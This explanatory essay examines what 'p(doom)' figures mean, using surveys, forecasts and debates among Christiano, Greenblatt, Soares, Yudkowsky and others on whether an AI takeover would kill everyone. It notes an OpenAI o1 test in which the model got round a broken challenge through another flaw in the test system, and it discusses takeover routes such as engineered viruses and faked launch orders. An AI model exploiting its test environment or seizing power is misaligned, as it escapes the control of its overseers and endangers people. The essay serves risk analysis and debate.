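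Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the training method behind ChatGPT, has given several estimates that show how much detail a single figure leaves out. The 50% chance in the headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* comes from his remark on a podcast that there might be "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. On the same podcast he gave 10–20% for an AI takeover that ends with many or most humans dead. In 2023 he also published a list of separate probabilities, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

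| Outcome | Christiano's probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AIs take over | 22% | 15% for AIs that humans build, plus 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for a takeover, plus 9% for mass death without one, plus 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

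A journalist could fairly report any of the three totals as Christiano's p(doom). More than half of the 46% comes from futures in which most people live (11% for takeovers without mass death and 15% for the other failures). The second row isn't a probability of extinction either, since "most humans" could die and leave hundreds of millions alive. Christiano himself mislabels the 9% for mass death without a takeover as "extinction" when he adds up the 46%. He also warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

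*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and permanently. He gives no number for this risk. The headline is about extinction, but in his 2023 list, the probability of a takeover in which most humans die was only half the total probability of a takeover.

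Scholarly writing has the same problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which covers every "existentially catastrophic" outcome. The list that follows puts Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, and readers can't tell whether he meant a 50% chance that everyone dies.

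Some speakers do define their figures. The blog post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which it defines as the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". The blogger adds about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The blogger's total for those outcomes is therefore about 10%, roughly four times the stated p(doom).

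In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimates a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the article gives the deadline as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures for AI researchers as a group come from AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group was asked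 about humans failing to control advanced AI, and a third group's question was limited to the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

The question combines the two outcomes, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each one was. A researcher who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% will answer 10%, and so will one who gives extinction 10% and disempowerment nothing. The word "similarly" is also ambiguous, and respondents may have differed on whether a comfortable life under AI rule was bad enough to include. The paper encourages a narrower reading, because the heading above these results is about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction", and a table caption describes them the same way.

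Researchers answered the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general wording. Across all three wordings (1,489 people), the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. As Portfolio warns, these are not probabilities of extinction alone.

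The median for the general wording rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but this doesn't show that researchers' fears doubled. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump when a small share of respondents change their minds. Only 51% of respondents in 2024 answered 10% or above, so that year's median could easily have been lower.

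The sample has limits too. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in such venues. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, reports the survey alongside interviews with current and former employees of those companies. Two of them estimated the chance of extinction itself. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers acknowledge that their selection isn't representative either.

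Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it framed the question. AI Impacts replies more generally in its FAQ that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Whoever is right about the bias, the combined outcome makes the survey less useful to anyone who wants to know how many researchers expect people to die.

Small changes in the question may also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had replaced free answers with bands and added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development with nobody trying to slow or steer it. The paper mentions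 both changes as possible reasons for the gap, along with AI progress since 2023 and the audience having chosen to attend. This one survey can't show how much each contributed.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked about extinction separately. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 80 experts on various risks. The institute defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median forecast was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

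| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024, all three wordings | The same | 100 years in one wording, none in the others | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | The same, with "unimpeded" added | Not comparable | 40–60% band |
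| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left because of AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left because of AI | 2100 | 3% |

Subtracting the 3% from the 5% doesn't show that researchers give disempowerment a 2% chance, because the two estimates came from different people and had different deadlines. The institute's two questions also leave out disempowerment without mass death, so a forecaster who was certain that AIs would peacefully take control of the world and keep everyone alive could have answered 0% to both.

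### The charge of motte-and-bailey

Nesov suspects that some speakers find the confusion convenient. He accuses people on both sides of using a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a weaker one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one.

Someone who fears extinction from AI may argue only that AI poses an existential risk, which is easier to defend because it also includes disempowerment. A speaker may also give a very high p(doom) that includes fairly mild disempowerment, while putting the probability of extinction at only 50%.

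An optimist may do the reverse by defending a low p(doom) that counts only extinction and letting the audience conclude that humanity will probably keep its future. *Levels of Doom* also describes people who want superintelligence for its own sake but talk about the abundance and stability it could bring. They may not much care whether humans end up in charge, and may even accept some risk of extinction.

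Nesov doesn't provide enough evidence for the accusation. In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker retreats to one meaning and later returns to the other, but Mann, Nesov's example of a speaker with a low estimate, gave a single figure that might have either meaning. One commenter suggested how p(doom) could have acquired two meanings without anyone being evasive. In this account, the people who first worked on existential risk cared about the distant future almost as much as the present. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, newcomers who cared mainly about the next few decades started using the term for what worried them.

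Other readers disputed how much the distinction matters. One thought it absurd to put missing out on distant galaxies in the same category as everyone dying violently. Nesov replied that humanity is the only known intelligent species that could claim those galaxies, and that it has no reason to give them up. That may be a good reason to value them, but few listeners will think of distant galaxies when they hear "doom".

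Another reader thought the middle outcome was too unlikely to deserve much attention, because an AI that took most of the universe but respected human boundaries would be "threading an incredibly fine needle". Nesov answered that a person's forecast shouldn't decide what a word means. If someone uses "doom" for any loss of control because she expects that to kill everyone, a listener who expects survivors will misunderstand her. He is right, since p(doom) is most useful for comparing the views of people who disagree.

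Another objection is that if AIs chose to leave humans the Solar System, they would evidently care about people to some extent, so they would probably also do broadly good things with the rest of the universe. The outcome might then not be an existential catastrophe. Nesov can't easily dismiss this objection, because his argument relies on AIs having some concern for humans. But AIs with only a minimal concern for human welfare might spare one planet and still fill the galaxies with things of no value.

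Nesov suggested that "doom" might cover even very slight disempowerment, but after a reader objected, he agreed that he had overstated the ambiguity in that direction.

His distinction also helps in judging arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects extinction and frames his case around it. Nesov thinks much of that case would still hold if AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it, and would then imply that disempowerment or worse is almost inevitable. So a critic who shows that AIs might spare people has answered the claim about extinction, but not necessarily the claim about disempowerment.

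Nesov proposes that people stop using "doom" and say how likely permanent disempowerment is. He notes that some claims are clear without this. Someone who says extinction is 95% likely leaves at most 5% for disempowerment, as does someone who puts existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, at 5%. But someone who says only that extinction is 20% likely could expect almost any future for the survivors.

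### Nielsen's objection to p(doom)

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, objects to the concept of a "probability of doom" however doom is defined. He believes that superintelligence poses a serious existential risk, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he calls the concept badly misleading because humanity's choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him after he repeatedly heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions couldn't change the outcome. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using it may lead people into mistakes, and he thinks its main use is as marketing.

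In his essay, Nielsen recalls fears from his youth, including the hole in the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol later did much to repair. Anyone estimating the probability of an ozone disaster in the early 1980s would largely have been guessing whether governments would act. Telling those governments that the chance was 30% would have given them little idea of what to do.

People do, however, assign sensible probabilities to wars and elections, which also depend on human choices. A p(doom) estimate becomes odd when the speaker can change the outcome. If the head of an AI company says that her p(doom) is 20%, she is partly predicting her own behaviour, and a listener might reasonably ask why she doesn't behave differently.

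Giving a conditional probability, the chance of one event if another happens, answers much of this objection. In a comment about his 2023 list, Christiano wrote that his 15% for a takeover by AIs that humans build would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. If nobody ever made such an effort, he thought an eventual takeover perhaps 80–90% likely, though he doubted that the assumption was fully coherent. Quoting the 50% alongside the 15% shows that Christiano expects people to work on preventing a takeover and thinks the risk would be more than three times as high if they didn't. Someone who hears only the 15% might conclude that the danger is modest and will take care of itself.

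## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

The prediction that everyone will die depends largely on the chance of human extinction given an AI takeover. Christiano's 2023 list implies about a 50% chance that AIs would kill most people if they took over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they accept that survival is possible but call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

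Both sides agree that people would die if AIs had all the power and no reason to keep them alive. They disagree about how likely AIs are to have such a reason, and about whether a very weak one would be enough. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all the probabilities in this debate are judgements.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares set out the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). It assumes a superintelligence that has goals of its own and is completely indifferent to humanity. In outline:

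1. Whatever the AI wants, extra energy and matter help it to get more of it, sooner.
2. Living things contain energy, so the AI gains by burning the biosphere (all life on Earth) as long as this yields more energy than it costs.
3. The AI also wants the sun's energy. If it encloses the sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, the Earth freezes and people die without the AI ever touching them.
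4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing them is easier than guarding against them forever.
5. So an indifferent AI has several reasons to kill everyone and no reason to hold back.

Soares recalls calculating that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, though he warns that he hadn't checked the figure for years. Even a small boost in energy could matter to an AI that wants to spread through the universe, because the universe's expansion is carrying galaxies out of reach. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die "as a side effect".

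A common objection is that the solar system is huge, so an AI could easily leave the Earth alone. Soares answers that the AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky notes that the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury magnate, is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Similarly, an AI may not give up even a tiny share of the sun's light if it gets nothing in return.

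The possibility of gains from trade doesn't show that a more capable AI would keep people alive. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more from trading with its neighbour than from seizing its land. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply.

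Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. He argues that companies train AIs to solve ever harder problems, which teaches them to be tenacious, and that a company would replace an AI that was content with very little. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start, so the model found another fault in the test system, started the program itself and read the answer. This is decent evidence that training can produce persistence, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would want all the sunlight.

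### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have.

Keeping humans alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, probably long before it finished a Dyson sphere. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by something closer to a month than a year. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison. Dealing with the danger of a rival superintelligence would also take few resources, at least for a very powerful AI. Another commenter pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth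 of the AI's resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Putting people in shelters and letting industry ruin the planet would take less. "Uploading" people, which means scanning their brains and running the copies on computers, would take the least, perhaps about a trillionth.

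Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that cared about people even that little could spare the resources to save them. But the same reasoning applies to dislike, since an AI that slightly preferred people dead could act on that preference with just as few resources.

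Several of Greenblatt's readers thought that fractions were the wrong way to measure how much an AI would give up to keep people alive. On Nesov's figure of about four billion reachable galaxies, a billionth is four galaxies. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, but always find a use for the matter that it values more. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to support one person could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in three billion years.

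Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. Even fairly utilitarian people, he argued, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and wouldn't kill aliens for their planet if leaving them alone meant giving up so little. His critics answered that such caring may be a human peculiarity that a superintelligence would not share.

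This disagreement matters more than exactly how many resources it would take to keep people alive. If an AI compares every possible use of each galaxy and picks the best, people survive only if keeping them alive is the best use of some resource. If it sets aside even a billionth of its resources for existing creatures, people probably survive. Nobody yet knows which kind of preference a superintelligence would have.

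### Why an AI might care slightly

An AI might come to care about people through its training. Today's AIs learn from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about treating people decently, and companies then train them to be helpful. Christiano thinks preferences form in a messy way, so a mind could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

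Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He also thinks a language model's ability to predict how a caring person talks is little evidence of whether the model cares. A commenter objected that companies now train models to favour some kinds of text over others, which goes beyond prediction. Soares replied that whatever a model had learned to value might only resemble what people value, and could diverge from it once the AI was powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted.

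In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still not give them a good future. Suppose it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere with how it treated humans. Even keen conservationists might remove malaria mosquitoes from nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them first.

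These examples support a claim about disempowerment better than one about extinction. People survive in several of them, for instance in a small world where the AI enforces the values of the 2020s forever. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are illustrations, not predictions, and they expect that reality would never start down this path. But a reader who accepts the examples has learned that an AI caring slightly about people seldom leads to a wonderful future, which Greenblatt doesn't dispute.

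An AI might also keep some humans alive in case it eventually met an alien civilisation, as it spread through space, that would pay for their survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, though he doesn't think this is what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone.

Some decision theorists believe that agents could strike bargains without communicating, which they call acausal trade. For example, a distant civilisation that had solved the alignment problem might want people here to survive. It couldn't contact the AI that ruled the Earth, but each might be able to work out how the other would behave. The civilisation could commit to spending some of its resources on whatever such AIs want, provided that they spare their humans. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare us.

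Christiano describes a version that relies on simulations. Civilisations that survived could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a test. He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds ("ECL"), the idea that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. The agent therefore has some reason to be generous to what other civilisations value. Soares wrote that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

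Even if such trades are possible, the buyers may not want what people want. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one, or a pleasant zoo, and that an AI that stored everyone as data could sell to the widest range of customers. Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider about as bad as death. He tentatively said that trade accounted for 60% of his hope that AIs would care, and the AIs' own preferences for 40%.

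### What could kill people anyway

An AI's slight concern for people would protect them only if saving them took few resources, and in a fight it might take many. Missiles, sabotage and rival AIs could still threaten an AI only a little more capable than humanity, and Christiano thinks it might kill a great many people to win, or carry out threats to make the rest give in. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes considered this by far the most plausible route to extinction, arguing that once enough robots exist to replace human workers, an engineered virus would make every later step simpler for the AI. Another commenter feared that an AI would provoke a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders.

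Greenblatt accepts that a takeover might kill most people but thinks it might also kill almost nobody. He argues that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could build up control gradually instead of risking the fiercer response that mass killing could provoke. His critics answered that coup leaders show restraint because they need people to rule and because they fear foreign sanctions, and that an AI would have neither reason. The coup comparison looks weak in light of that reply, but his argument about gradual control doesn't depend on it. He also guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

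Competition among AIs could put any AI that spared people at a disadvantage. Finishing a factory two days sooner would hardly change the total resources AIs end up with, but it could decide which AI gets most of them. If several AIs were racing or at war, one that paused to protect people might lose everything. In 2023, Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would keep such conflicts short.

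An AI might also be impatient. Greenblatt's estimate of how much an AI would lose by sparing people assumes that it values resources in the distant future about as much as resources now. If waiting a month meant losing more than a millionth of what it cared about, an AI with only a billionth of its concern devoted to people wouldn't wait. He adds that very impatient AIs would have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

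An AI that cared slightly about people might also never get round to saving them. People and organisations rarely act on extremely small priorities that differ from everything else they are doing, because even an easy task takes attention. Greenblatt thinks this outcome is plausible but unlikely.

Finally, some AIs might want to harm people or change them beyond recognition. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could develop odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to cause many deaths.

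### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined these considerations into a rough calculation. The figures below assume an AI takeover and exclude cases in which AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
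| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | No figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | No figure; about 50% of people die on average | about 25% |

The figure for industry starts with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He estimates a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs care much more, with over a thousandth of their motivation directed at keeping people alive. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and multiplying 85% by 85% gives 72%. Some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth, which raises the chance that most people survive the effects of industry to around 75% and leaves the 25% in the table.

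The three figures for extinction add up to 24%, close to his total of about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he guesses that about 35% of people die. The expected share of people who die is therefore:

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 25% + 26% ≈ 50%

That is about four billion deaths among the eight billion people alive. Greenblatt is averaging over very different outcomes, not predicting that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

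He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that we are living in a simulation. His estimates have changed over the years. Commenting on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that in that case they would kill everyone, which makes extinction 33% likely. He later cut the chance of more than 99% dying to 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industry kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If the last figure covers industry alone, as the 15% in the table does, his total for extinction would rise to roughly a third.

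### Higher estimates

The calculation is very sensitive to the 85%. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. This included about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for acausal trade with humans who had solved alignment, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. Part of the reasoning was that good values are hard to instil, so if companies had managed it, there would probably have been no takeover. Replacing the 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's calculation, and keeping his 20%, gives a 12% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. Industry would then kill a large share of people in most of the remaining 88% of takeovers.

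John Clark Levin reached a high figure by a different argument. He finds it hard to believe that a takeover would kill billions and leave billions alive. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can soar. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh its choices in terms of galaxies, since today's AIs often misbehave when they slip into a delusional or malicious persona.

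Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure is right if the takeovers are exactly the outcomes in the first two groups and those in the second group kill half of all people on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%. But if takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70%.

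| Who | Everyone dies, given a takeover | Expected share of people who die, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No figure | No figure; about a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | about 25% | about 50% |
| Levin | about 78% on the reading above, including cases with a tiny remnant | about 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No figure; "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival | No figure |

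Levin's argument is strongest against the middle of Greenblatt's range, where a takeover kills a huge number of people but leaves a huge number alive. It is weaker against the possibility that an AI takes power quietly and then leaves people alone, which Greenblatt and Christiano think is quite likely. If they are right, Levin's 89% is too high.

### What counts as death

The probability of extinction also depends on whether an uploaded person counts as alive. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it after thinking it over. He does if the person would still object on reflection, and he agreed with a commenter that a stored copy nobody ever runs is dead. He also counts changes made without informed consent as deaths if the person would consider them about as bad as death, or if they turn the person into someone extremely different. Greenblatt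 would say that everyone had died if an AI rewired their brains to adore it, even if their bodies survived.

By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to be dead, in this sense, within 300 years. If people freely choose to become something quite inhuman, that isn't extinction. He leaves aside cases in which an AI later creates new humans with no real connection to those alive now, so Nesov's scenario of humanity rebuilt from archives would not count as survival.

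Soares is stricter about what counts as survival. He excludes cases where an AI keeps an optimised imitation of humanity, or where it destroys people's bodies and aliens later revive them from stored data. He compares such possibilities to an afterlife, noting that most people believe in one and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. When he says people will die, he means that something will destroy their bodies, whatever might happen to copies of them.

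Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether uploading people counts as killing them. Suppose that out of 100 takeovers, AIs kill everyone outright in 25, upload everyone without asking in 30, and leave people physically alive in 45. Someone who thinks her upload would still be her would put extinction at 25%, while someone who thinks the scan would kill her and create a copy would put it at 55%, even though they agree on what the AIs would do. One of Greenblatt's readers suspected that many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than ordinary death.

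Greenblatt doubted that counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would change his numbers much. He expects the main drawback of saving people, for the AIs, to be the delay while they round people up, which is about the same whether they then scan people or shelter them. An AI that wanted to respect people's wishes could therefore keep their bodies alive with little extra effort. His critic thought preserving humans exactly as they are was a very specific outcome to expect, even from a kind AI. When Greenblatt later revised his estimate, he attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

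### Whether the answer should change what people do

Greenblatt doesn't think it should usually affect decisions much whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, because either way humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and also cares whether humanity goes on to build a flourishing civilisation. Levin's estimate is much higher, but he agrees that the difference wouldn't affect what people should do on most views of the world.

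That agreement comes mostly from people who care a great deal about the long-term future. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether somebody will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares doubted this, and guessed that people who say they care mainly about their own and their families' lives would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. Separately, the commenter thought that overstating the danger would mislead people.

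The difference between these estimates can matter to someone who does judge AI by what happens to people now alive. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, her chance of dying in one is 10% by Greenblatt's estimate and about 18% by Levin's. Both risks are appalling, but a patient who hopes AI will soon cure her disease might accept the first and refuse the second.

The likely cause of death also affects how to prepare. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce those deaths even if they didn't ultimately prevent a takeover. Better defences against engineered viruses might save many lives if the main danger is a weak AI fighting for control, but they wouldn't help if the oceans were boiling.

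## The dispute over the sentence "everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares summed up their argument in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers have argued about the title since the book came out in September 2025, and many of the critics are worried about AI too. Some think the argument is wrong, while others accept much of it but dislike the title's wording.

The title is a narrower claim than it first appears when its conditions are included, but it still expresses far more confidence than many worried researchers would.

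### The conditions behind the title

The full sentence, printed in bold in the book, states that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. The sentence gives no probability. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a critical LessWrong post (IABIED is the book's usual abbreviation), takes the book to imply a probability of more than 90%.

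Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, defends the title in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't confidently say when superintelligence will arrive, and that the word "if" leaves open whether anyone will build it. They don't object to all AI, and have some hope for narrow systems that solve biomedical problems. Their call to shut down the most advanced AI development is a separate conclusion, which a reader could reject while accepting the title.

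Someone could agree with the title and still be fairly optimistic. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if a company builds superintelligence with today's understanding of AI, but only a 20% chance that any company will do so, because she expects researchers to understand AI much better by the time superintelligence is built. She would put the chance of everyone dying this way at 19%. People who hear her endorse the title will probably assume she thinks it is far more likely.

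The conditions are also vague. Arnold takes "it" to mean an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. One commenter had thought the book was arguing that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, rather than assuming it. On Arnold's definition, an AI that outperformed every scientist but couldn't defeat humanity would not be "it", so its failure to kill everyone wouldn't count against the title. This definition makes the title easier to defend, but leaves open whether anyone is likely to build such an AI.

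Arnold thinks the book uses "current techniques" to refer to AIs that companies grow more than they design. Their training is so opaque that developers can't predict how powerful the next model will be or how it will handle unusual cases. If researchers learned to make such predictions with reasonable confidence, he would say the condition no longer held. He accepts that the book is slightly unclear about this.

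Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *The title is reasonable*, called this a motte-and-bailey. The easily defended claim is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence directly, by scaling up current methods without understanding them any better. The bold claim is that everyone will die on our present course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause (more than 15 years, for example). Greenblatt expects companies to have a huge amount of AI labour before anyone reaches superintelligence, so the techniques could be very different by then. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mean to include that case.

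Another commenter replied that the two claims are close, because most people have never heard of the danger and would happily approve a training run that could kill them. Arnold admitted that his phrasing had been a little "motte-and-bailey-ish" and decided to add to the post that people can reasonably disagree about how much techniques would have to change. Greenblatt has the stronger argument. People who see the title in a bookshop will take it as a warning about what companies are actually doing, and they can't learn from the narrow claim alone how much danger they are in.

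*The IABIED statement is not literally true* goes further and offers a counterexample. In outline:

1. With techniques like today's, companies could probably build AIs about as clever, cooperative and decent as the writer's friends.
2. A company could run billions of copies of such an AI at 100 times human speed.
3. Working together, the copies would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war, so they would count as a superintelligence by the book's definition.
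4. With precautions, such as retiring each copy after a while and having newer copies watch older ones, they would probably not kill everyone.
5. So somebody could build a superintelligence with techniques like today's without everyone dying.

The writer calls this argument "somewhat pedantic" and doesn't expect anyone to build superintelligence this way. One reader compared it to answering a warning that a nuclear launch would kill a billion people by saying the missiles could all land in the ocean. Others doubted the fourth step. AIs that behave well under normal conditions might not do so among billions of copies of themselves, and today's language models soon become very strange when left to talk to one another.

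The comparison with missiles is fair, since a warning normally describes what would happen, not everything that could. But it is harder to dismiss the post's complaint that nobody knows which version of the sentence Yudkowsky and Soares would defend if pressed, because critics can't easily test a claim if they don't know what would count against it.

### Exaggeration, overconfidence and crowding out

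Arnold had heard three complaints from people who thought that the title was irresponsible as well as mistaken.

Some said that Yudkowsky and Soares had exaggerated. Arnold answers that the two have written consistently for years that they expect this outcome, so they plainly believe the title. Not lying doesn't make them right, however. Arnold estimates that if somebody builds "it", there is a chance of about 60% that everyone dies and 80% that the results are "unrecoverably catastrophic". By those figures, the title has about a 40% chance of being false, although half of that 40% consists of unrecoverable catastrophes that at least some people survive.

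Part of the disagreement comes from Soares's strict view of what counts as survival. In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he thought most people would be confused by the caveat "except maybe backups of us will be sold to aliens". Greenblatt replied that he expects some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense after most AI takeovers. The caveat he wants, that some people might survive, is much easier to understand than the one Soares rejects.

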